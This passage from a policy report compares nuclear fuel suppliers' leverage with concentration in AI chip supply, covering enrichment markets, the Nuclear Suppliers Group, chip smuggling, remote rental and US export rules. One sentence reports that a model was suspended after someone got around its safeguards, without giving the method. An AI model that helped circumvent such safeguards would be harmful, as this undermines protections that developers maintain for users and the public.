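The American share later fell much further than GAO had forecast. According to Nuclear News' *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026), the United States had 64% of world enrichment in 1985 and less than 1% in 2024. These percentages include the American market, so they are not directly comparable with GAO's, but the decline is clear.

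Technology explains much of the fall. Centrifuges need about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a fiftieth of what diffusion uses, but the United States kept its old diffusion plants running for decades. The last one, at Paducah in Kentucky, stopped enriching in 2013. Policy contributed too, because the government wanted to leave the business and believed private companies would do better (Wald, 2023, *The U.S. nuclear fuel Gordian knot*). The main American attempt at a commercial centrifuge plant, in Ohio, ran short of money in 2009, and its test machines shut down in 2016. By then the 2011 Fukushima accident had cut demand for fuel, and the market price of an SWU had dropped from $160 to $60 in six years.

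### Competing suppliers and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

A second seller of fuel helps a customer escape the first seller's terms without bringing it much closer to a bomb. If the second seller offers enrichment or reprocessing plants, it can also bring the customer closer to a bomb. By the mid-1970s suppliers were offering such plants to win reactor orders. In 1975 West Germany agreed to provide Brazil with eight reactors, a fuel factory, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. France signed contracts for reprocessing plants with South Korea and Pakistan.

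In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) bases a theory of the spread of nuclear weapons on this kind of competition. She divides participants into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop others from getting the bomb. Each supplier fears losing the sale to a rival, so buyers can get lower prices, more capable equipment, looser rules on its use and weaker safeguards. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one supplier benefits, because the supplier knows that others exist.

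India is her clearest example. In the 1950s it negotiated with the United States and the Soviet Union at the same time and made sure each knew what the other might offer. It did the same with Britain and France, which were allies but competed for exports. India obtained its first research reactor design from Britain on better terms than France had offered. Canada and the United States then supplied a heavy-water reactor, and an American firm contributed to the design of a reprocessing plant. India used plutonium from these facilities in its nuclear test of 1974.

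Thwarters can respond by organising a supplier cartel, a group of suppliers that agree on terms of sale so that buyers cannot play one off against another. In Gheorghe's account, an effective cartel stops members from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lack them, and makes all members demand the same safeguards on whatever they do sell. She argues that a cartel is easiest to maintain when one great power dominates the world, harder when there are two, and hardest when there are several. Intense rivalry between great powers also makes a cartel harder to maintain, because each has reasons to undermine the others.

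The Nuclear Suppliers Group was an attempt at a supplier cartel. Seven countries held its first meetings in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Eight more joined in 1976, when the group agreed on export guidelines. The two superpowers wanted strict limits on sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, while France, West Germany and Japan resisted.

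The guidelines were an informal agreement without a treaty, and they did not cancel existing contracts. France stopped offering reprocessing plants in 1976 and West Germany in 1977, but both applied the change only to future sales, and West Germany kept its contract with Brazil. South Korea, however, cancelled its deal for a French plant under American pressure. Gheorghe calls the group highly effective from the start, whereas SIPRI, writing only a few years after the events, says American efforts to stop the disputed sales through the group were unsuccessful. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a group that could not cancel old deals could still discourage new ones.

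The group became stricter after 1991, when inspectors and soldiers in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons programme that had used foreign help. Members agreed to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, before making any new sale. They also extended controls to equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. According to Gheorghe, they also banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the few later transfers went to countries that already had the technology. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa joined the group. Pakistan stayed outside, and its centrifuge technology reached Iran and North Korea.

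The group is a cartel only in the sense that its members have agreed not to compete on safeguards. They still compete to sell reactors and enrichment, and they do not fix the price of fuel or share out customers. A member that demands more than the common terms therefore does so without the others' support. The United States did this in 1978, when it used a new law to claim the right to approve or refuse the reprocessing of any fuel it had supplied. Some customers gave such policies as a reason for buying elsewhere, and others obtained a clause that let them end their contracts without charge if Congress added further export conditions.

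To test her theory, Gheorghe used archives, interviews and sources in eight languages to identify who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compared the trade in each period with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons.

| Period | Great powers | Nuclear market | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Competitive, with few restrictions | 7 |
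| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Regulated by the suppliers' group | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Tightly controlled | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

The pattern matches her prediction. New nuclear-armed states appeared about once every four years in the first period, once every eight in the second and once in 24 years in the third. But there are only ten cases, and the early ones include the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, all of which had strong reasons to build a bomb and large programmes of their own. American secrecy and refusals failed to stop the Soviet Union, Britain or France, so a cartel probably would not have stopped them either.

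Early (2020), in a review of the article, finds the influence of great-power politics plausible but thinks other causes explain the trend more easily. One is the growth of the non-proliferation system, which includes the NPT, regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and a 2004 United Nations resolution requiring every state to control sensitive exports. Another is that suppliers learned from experience. They shared technology freely in the 1950s because they underestimated the danger, and recognized it after India's nuclear test.

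Gheorghe's own figures are consistent with Early's first explanation. She counts twelve states that were seeking nuclear weapons, or the ability to make them at short notice, between 1975 and 1980, but only one, Saudi Arabia, by 2014. A cartel restricts what states can buy, and some may have stopped trying because they saw no prospect of success. Others may have lost interest or come to value the treaties they had joined.

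The two accounts differ most about the future. Gheorghe expects the cartel to weaken as the world moves towards several competing great powers. If Early is right that suppliers have learned a lasting lesson, the restrictions could survive renewed rivalry. Early notes that Gheorghe's data contain no period with several great powers, and suggests that the next 10 to 20 years will test which account is right.

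### Who enriches uranium now

Four companies own almost all of the world's commercial enrichment capacity. The figures below are the World Nuclear Association's 2023 projections for 2025.

| Company | Owners or home country | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russian state | 27.1 | 43% |
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, German utilities | 17.9 | 28% |
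| CNNC | Chinese state | 10.0 | 16% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 12% |
| Others | Mainly Japan and Brazil | 0.4 | Under 1% |

Russia thus has the largest share by a wide margin. American reactor operators bought 3.28 million separative work units (SWU) from Russia in 2025, almost 26% of their purchases, up from 17% a decade earlier, according to government data in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026).

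A 2024 US law bans imports of Russian enriched uranium, but the government can grant waivers until 1 January 2028 to operators that have no other workable source. Power Magazine reports that the industry is preparing for a possible shortage in the late 2020s and early 2030s. Sobalvarro (2025) estimates that giving up Russian supply would leave the United States about 25% short, and expects allied countries to fill much of the gap because most new American plants will not be ready in time.

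The European Union has not banned Russian enrichment. S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026) reports that EU utilities received 2.735 million SWU from Russia in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, although Russia's share fell from 23.6% to 22.6%. Plants within the EU supplied 72.9%.

Western companies are building more capacity to enrich uranium. *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), a survey by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, lists the main projects. Orano is adding 2.5 million SWU a year at Tricastin, with production due to start in 2028. Urenco is adding about 1.5 million in the Netherlands by 2030, 0.3 million in Germany, and about 0.35 million at its New Mexico plant between April 2026 and the end of 2027. These additions total about 4.65 million SWU, roughly three-quarters of the 6 million that American and European operators bought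 from Russia in 2025. Growing demand would widen the gap, but existing fuel stocks could cover part of it for a time.

The largest American projects will take longer. In August 2026 Urenco began building a further 2.1 million SWU of capacity in New Mexico, which will start producing in 2032 and reach full output by 2036. Orano has applied to build a plant of 7.4 million SWU in Tennessee. Centrus, the American company behind the failed centrifuge project in Ohio, has a $900 million agreement with the Department of Energy, mainly to make fuel for new types of reactor, which is enriched to a higher level than ordinary fuel but still below 20%.

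China is adding enrichment capacity faster. Using satellite images, Zhang (2026) estimates that two new plants will bring Chinese capacity to about 14.4 million SWU by late 2026 or 2027, and that a third could add another 1.5 to 2 million. Much of this will serve China's own reactors, but CNNC is also seeking customers abroad.

In the 1960s the United States dominated enrichment and wanted to use that position to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Today it would need the cooperation of Urenco's and Orano's owners to attach conditions against the spread of nuclear weapons to a large supply of fuel. Urenco owns even the working enrichment plant in New Mexico, which the American government regulates but does not manage. A country that finds Western terms too strict can ask Russia for fuel, and increasingly China. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and have agreed to its safeguards,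 but each decides whether to demand anything more, such as a promise not to enrich.

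## How concentrated AI compute supply is

Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer suppliers to choose from than buyers of enriched uranium. A country that wants large numbers of these chips has to rely on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Very few companies can make the chips, but many more own and use them.

### The companies that make the chips

The most concentrated step is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, for which only ASML makes the machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). heise online's *Lithography systems* lists the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf among those ASML needs to expand production. The Dutch government decides where the finished machines may go, but Germany could in principle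 interrupt their production.

ASML also has 98.7% of the market for the best older machines, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print through a thin layer of water, a method called immersion. Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. An immersion machine can print 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure and 7-nanometre chips in several.

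TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for making chips to other companies' designs in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had 5.4%. These figures cover all kinds of chips. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher, because few other factories can make them.

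Three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. In the same quarter, SK hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. SK hynix had 58% three months earlier. The share it lost to Samsung made little difference to the South Korean government, which has authority over both companies.

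| Step | Largest company | Others | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | None | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, 50% | Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, about 25% | Four other American companies, about 46% together | United States |
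| Uranium enrichment, for comparison | Rosatom, 43% | Urenco 28%, CNNC 16%, Orano 12% | Russia, Urenco's owners, China, France |

The United States has some control over every step of chip production because it claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology. It uses this authority to ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea.

The enrichment companies all sell the same service, so a power company refused by one can ask the other three. ASML, TSMC and SK hynix do different jobs, and making the most advanced AI chips requires all three. The Netherlands or Taiwan could therefore stop production of those chips on its own, whereas cutting off a country's enriched uranium requires all the main suppliers to agree. Relying on all three companies also makes promises harder to keep, because if the United States promises another country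 chips for ten years, it depends on Taiwan and South Korea to keep making them.

### Who designs, owns and uses them

Nvidia supplies most of the computing power of the large American cloud companies, except Google. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's own chips, called TPUs, have the combined power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the world total. Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. All four companies are American, so the United States has authority over most advanced AI chip designs outside China.

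Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. By Epoch AI's count, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is less concentrated among companies than chipmaking or uranium enrichment is, but American companies still own most of the compute.

The users are more varied, because all of these companies except Meta rent out chips on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

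The chips are also spreading to more countries. In April 2025 about 75% of the world's AI compute was in the United States, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Since 2025, companies have announced data centres in India that would add almost 20 gigawatts if all were built. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia also plan large projects.

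### What the factory cannot control

A government with authority over TSMC or Nvidia can decide how many new chips reach the market and who buys them first, but it has less control over later sales and rentals. Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which sells them to a data-centre company, which rents them to a developer in another country. The company that manufactured the chips has no control over that rental and may not know about it.

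AI chip sales are growing so quickly that a government that controlled every AI chip factory could decide within a few years who bought most of the world's AI compute. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chips shipped in the last two years make up most of the total compute, even assuming that chips never wear out.

However, the seller of a chip does not control which models run on it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American dominance of chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread on. Smuggling further weakens control. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

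To control how chips are used, the United States would have to work mainly through its cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI compute. If the law allowed, it could order them to refuse a customer, but the order would not cover chips that foreign companies own.

Chipmaking machines are easier to control after a sale than chips, because the machines need regular servicing and spare parts. Goujon and colleagues expect the foreign machines in Chinese factories to degrade and eventually fail without them. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on just 343 DUV lithography machines to make advanced chips. Chiu argues that American and allied servicing is helping China improve its own machines, and that existing American rules could restrict this servicing. A company that makes these machines therefore keeps some power over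 its customer for years, as a fuel supplier does over a reactor operator.

### What the United States needs from its allies

American companies design the best AI chips but depend on Taiwan to make most of them and on South Korea for most of their memory. If TSMC stopped production, Samsung could not quickly replace it, because its contract chipmaking sales are less than a tenth of TSMC's. Without South Korean memory, Micron's 18% share of high-bandwidth memory would cover only a small part of American demand.

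The United States can stop Nvidia's sales to China on its own. But it needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from making its own chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies make and service much of the chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use American authority over foreign products to force both countries to restrict sales of spare parts and servicing for Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues warn that China could retaliate by restricting magnets, tungsten and other materials that the equipment makers need.

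The Netherlands would lose a lot of business by cooperating fully. In 2025 China bought 33% of ASML's machines by number, down from 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. South Korea bought 25%, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%. China may account for a smaller share of ASML's profits than of its machine sales, because it cannot buy the company's most expensive machines.

Japan has a similar problem, because its toolmakers are already losing ground in China. Late in 2025 the Chinese company Naura overtook both Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA to become the third-largest supplier in China of chipmaking tools other than lithography machines. A Japanese company that withdraws from China may never win its customers back.

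The controls stop South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. But the controls also protect South Korean sales by limiting the tools that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese competitor in ordinary memory, can buy. CXMT's share of world capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024. Taiwan probably has the strongest reason to follow American policy, since it relies on American support against China.

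All these allies also buy American AI, and they have seen that access can end suddenly. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model days after launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards. Goujon and colleagues describe this as an abrupt export-control shutdown that affected all users, and say it provoked a backlash among middle powers.

American export controls have generally been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank, so foreign companies have filled the gap left by American suppliers. The United States had the same problem in 1978, when it demanded more than the terms nuclear suppliers had in common. The Nuclear Suppliers Group at least gave exporters a shared minimum. Goujon and colleagues find no comparably robust framework behind American efforts to keep other countries from buying Chinese AI chips, and call those efforts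 ad hoc.

### China's own production

SMIC can make AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei without EUV machines, using a 7-nanometre process. TSMC's capacity for more advanced processes alone is over 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC. American restrictions on equipment make it hard for SMIC to move to more advanced processes without producing many more defective chips.

Chinese output could still grow quickly. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027 if it devoted a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity to them and most were defective. If it devoted half its capacity and half the processors worked, it could make more than 6 million.

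Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and each is much more powerful than one of Huawei's Ascend chips. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. On that estimate, 6 million Ascends would match only about 0.75 to 1.2 million of Nvidia's leading chips. Feith thought Nvidia's best chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

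A shortage of memory may keep production lower still. Huawei cannot legally buy foreign high-bandwidth memory and has only limited stocks. CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3, an older type, in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues call its ability to deliver "unproven". CXMT could still succeed. China depended entirely on foreign memory in 2015, and CXMT's ordinary memory is now only two to three years behind the best. Another Chinese company, Yangtze Memory Technologies, had 13% of the world market for NAND storage memory in early 2026, despite American restrictions that began in 2022.

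China's own lithography machines have also improved. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and was due to deliver the first ones that year to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. At the end of October, Chiu still judged the machines not ready for production.

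A month before the news from Shanghai, Low and colleagues had suggested the mid-2030s as the starting point for forecasts of when China will make immersion machines on a commercial scale. The news does not refute them, because planned output is only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). At that rate, China would need almost 70 years to replace the 343 machines it relies on now. Output will presumably rise, but a few working machines would not end China's dependence on foreign ones.

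China is further behind in EUV. James reports that its prototype has not made any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the light source produced just 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. A complete machine needs much more, including extremely precise optics. Low and colleagues suggest that commercial Chinese EUV will arrive in the late 2030s.

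Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment. But sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown about 36% a year since mid-2024, while those of the five largest foreign companies in China have fallen about 3% a year.

### Estimates of the gap

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The five large American companies owned about 14 times as much. The count leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad, so it understates how much compute they could use.

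*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compared all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, with the compute installed in the United States. It made this comparison under two possible American policies. Under a "transactional" policy, the United States would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it would close off foreign rental and smuggling and withdraw licences to sell China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip.

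| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if Chinese output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would raise the American lead over China in AI compute in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This implies that about half of China's compute that year would otherwise come through channels the United States could close.

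Judging by the 2030 figures, the United States would also have more leverage if Chinese production grew slowly. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in every case. If Chinese output grows slowly, China has about 6 units under strict enforcement and 20 under the transactional policy. If it grows quickly, China has 20 and 33. American supply adds about 14 units either way, but that more than triples China's compute when its output grows slowly and raises it by only about two-thirds when its output grows quickly. China would probably give up more for those units if it had only 6 of its own.

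Rhodium Group thinks a "muddled path" between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among White House advisers keep the United States from committing to either.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives figures that make China look weaker. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry if it tightened its controls. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls and competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in showing that controls work.

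The figure of 11 times is nevertheless close to Rhodium Group's 12 times for 2027 under strict enforcement. The Huawei percentages cover only one year's production by one company in each country. They leave out American chips from Google and Amazon, and everything China buys, smuggles or rents. The 2% for 2027 also depends on a forecast of Huawei's output, and Goujon and colleagues' estimates of that output vary fivefold.

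### Whether the lead can last

In a June 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that control of chips could support anything like the nuclear regime. They think AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that others can't get without the suppliers' cooperation. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, other countries can learn to make them, and export controls give those countries more reason to try.

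They also argue that the lead is only partial, because slightly less advanced chipmaking is spreading quickly and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. AI becomes more useful by degrees, unlike a nuclear weapon, which a country either has or does not. If freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less need for large stocks of restricted chips.

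Enriched uranium did not meet Horowitz and Kahn's standard of excludability either. France and China built their own enrichment plants in the 1960s, but the United States still dominated the market, and other countries continued to depend on American fuel. A supplier has leverage as long as the buyer's alternative is much worse, even if that alternative will eventually improve. ASML took decades to develop EUV lithography, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time. Ten years might be long enough to negotiate and implement an agreement.

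Their argument that the lead is partial is harder to answer. American companies spent about five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Over the same period, Goujon and colleagues find, Chinese developers narrowed the gap in model capabilities. But these developers also used smuggled and rented American chips and trained their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), so their progress doesn't show what they could do with Chinese chips alone.

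A well-enforced cut-off would provide better evidence. Anthropic predicts that if the United States stops both distillation and illicit access to chips, American models could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese developers stayed only a few months behind after losing both, Horowitz and Kahn would be right that chips give suppliers little power over what others can do with AI. An American rule from November 2026 restricting the renting of chips abroad begins such a test, but the results will be weak evidence while smuggling and distillation continue.

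The case for a lasting lead over China would weaken considerably if SMIC made large numbers of AI chips on Chinese lithography machines before 2030, or if CXMT could supply enough high-bandwidth memory for millions of Ascend chips. It would strengthen if Chinese production remained small despite heavy government spending, including a national chip fund of $47.5 billion.

American leverage over other countries depends on whether China has chips to export. Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, with little success under American pressure. Goujon and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to have little capacity to compete abroad before 2030. If Huawei could export hundreds of thousands of chips a year, those countries would have an alternative supplier, as buyers of American uranium enrichment did once the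 Soviet Union entered the market.

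## Ways to obtain the capability without the supplier's consent

A government that rejects a supplier's terms may still be able to get a bomb or a leading AI model by another route. In the simple model of leverage, another route improves the buyer's best alternative, so the supplier can get less in return for its goods. The nuclear routes took about a decade or more and suited only very determined governments. The AI routes are faster, and one is free, but some only let a country use an existing model, without giving it the means to train a better one.

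### Three nuclear routes

A country can avoid enrichment by choosing a reactor that runs on natural uranium. Many such reactors use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so enough remain to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium. A country that can reprocess the used fuel also gets plutonium for a bomb.

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960, and a reprocessing plant at the same site began separating plutonium in the mid-1960s. India exploded a device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. Technical work explains only part of the 14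 years between the reactor's start and the test, because Indian leaders disagreed for years about whether to build a bomb. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after the test, but India kept the reactor and could make the fuel for it.

Pakistan copied its enrichment technology. From 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In that job he saw centrifuge designs and helped translate some of them. He went home at the end of 1975 with drawings and the names of companies that made the parts. No supplier would have sold Pakistan a centrifuge plant, but European companies sold it many of the components, because export laws then covered few of them. Pakistan enriched a little uranium in 1978 and was making bomb-grade material by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan's return.

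Khan later used the same contacts to sell designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's experience suggests that designs and equipment were not enough to enrich uranium. Libya began buying in 1997 and ordered about 10,000 centrifuges, but it had produced no enriched uranium by October 2003, when the United States and its partners stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts there. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

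South Africa developed its own enrichment process, which spun uranium gas inside a stationary tube, although historians still argue about how much foreign help it had. It began building the plant around 1970. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had made enough for a weapon by the end of 1979.

Determined governments could therefore do without a supplier's consent, but few tried. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud argues that even countries of modest means could have built a bomb, and that the main reason only nine states have one is that most others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. Treaties, alliances and the threat of sanctions influenced that decision. For a country that mainly wanted electricity, buying fuel was far better than ten years of secret work. Fuel suppliers could therefore keep leverage over most of their customers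 even after India and Pakistan had shown that countries could do without their consent.

### Smuggled chips

An AI chip bought through a front company works as well as one bought legally. Typically, a little-known company in South-East Asia orders far more servers than its business seems to need, and brokers move them to China. Selling them is legal in China, so dealers there can advertise.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's.

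Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total amount of smuggled compute. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gave a median of 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that goes undetected, for which Epoch AI allowed anything from a fifth to nine-tenths.

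Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates partly depend on each other, which weakens the confirmation they provide. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Customs records offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold gap is rare.

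Smugglers use channels other than Malaysia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities. According to financing documents described in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

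Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. A government that badly wants them can afford that, so high prices alone will not preserve the supplier's leverage. Getting enough of them is a bigger problem, since a single order for tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies had a simpler option, which was to rent Nvidia servers over the internet from a company based outside China. That company bought the servers and installed them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. This was generally legal because American controls applied to the shipment of the chips, and the chips never entered China.

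According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Chinese companies probably also rented chips in the United States, but less often, because the American government can gather intelligence more easily there. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began to map the practice in August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

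Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, is the best-known provider. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

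American officials suspect that Megaspeed also smuggled chips. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the company's Nvidia chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies any smuggling, and nobody has proved that the chips went to China. Still, Nvidia needed repeated visits to locate them, even with Megaspeed's cooperation.

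The American government was slow to act. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials in charge. On 23 November 2026, after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive, the department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities, barring them from buying advanced chips without a licence. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the department's stated reason, a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users.

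Four days earlier, a broader rule had taken effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future supplies.

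The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is only about 760 H100s, while training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work across connected sites.

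The rule also requires a licence for almost any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the company receiving them is American. It exempts chips that Chinese companies use for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption may be difficult to police. Buyers can also misrepresent who owns them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified at least two Nvidia customers in the United States with Chinese owners.

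The rule is already affecting Chinese developers' plans. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. This suggests that the company has no equally good source of compute at home. Some Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

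When chips are rented, the supplier can correct its mistake because the provider can end access at once. The bureau will also judge licence applications case by case, so in principle it could let a Chinese developer keep renting in return for agreed conduct. This would replace denial with conditional supply.

### Routes with no close nuclear parallel

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Better model designs, training methods and choices of data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which provides the most widely used measurement, compared models released from 2012 to 2023 and found that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

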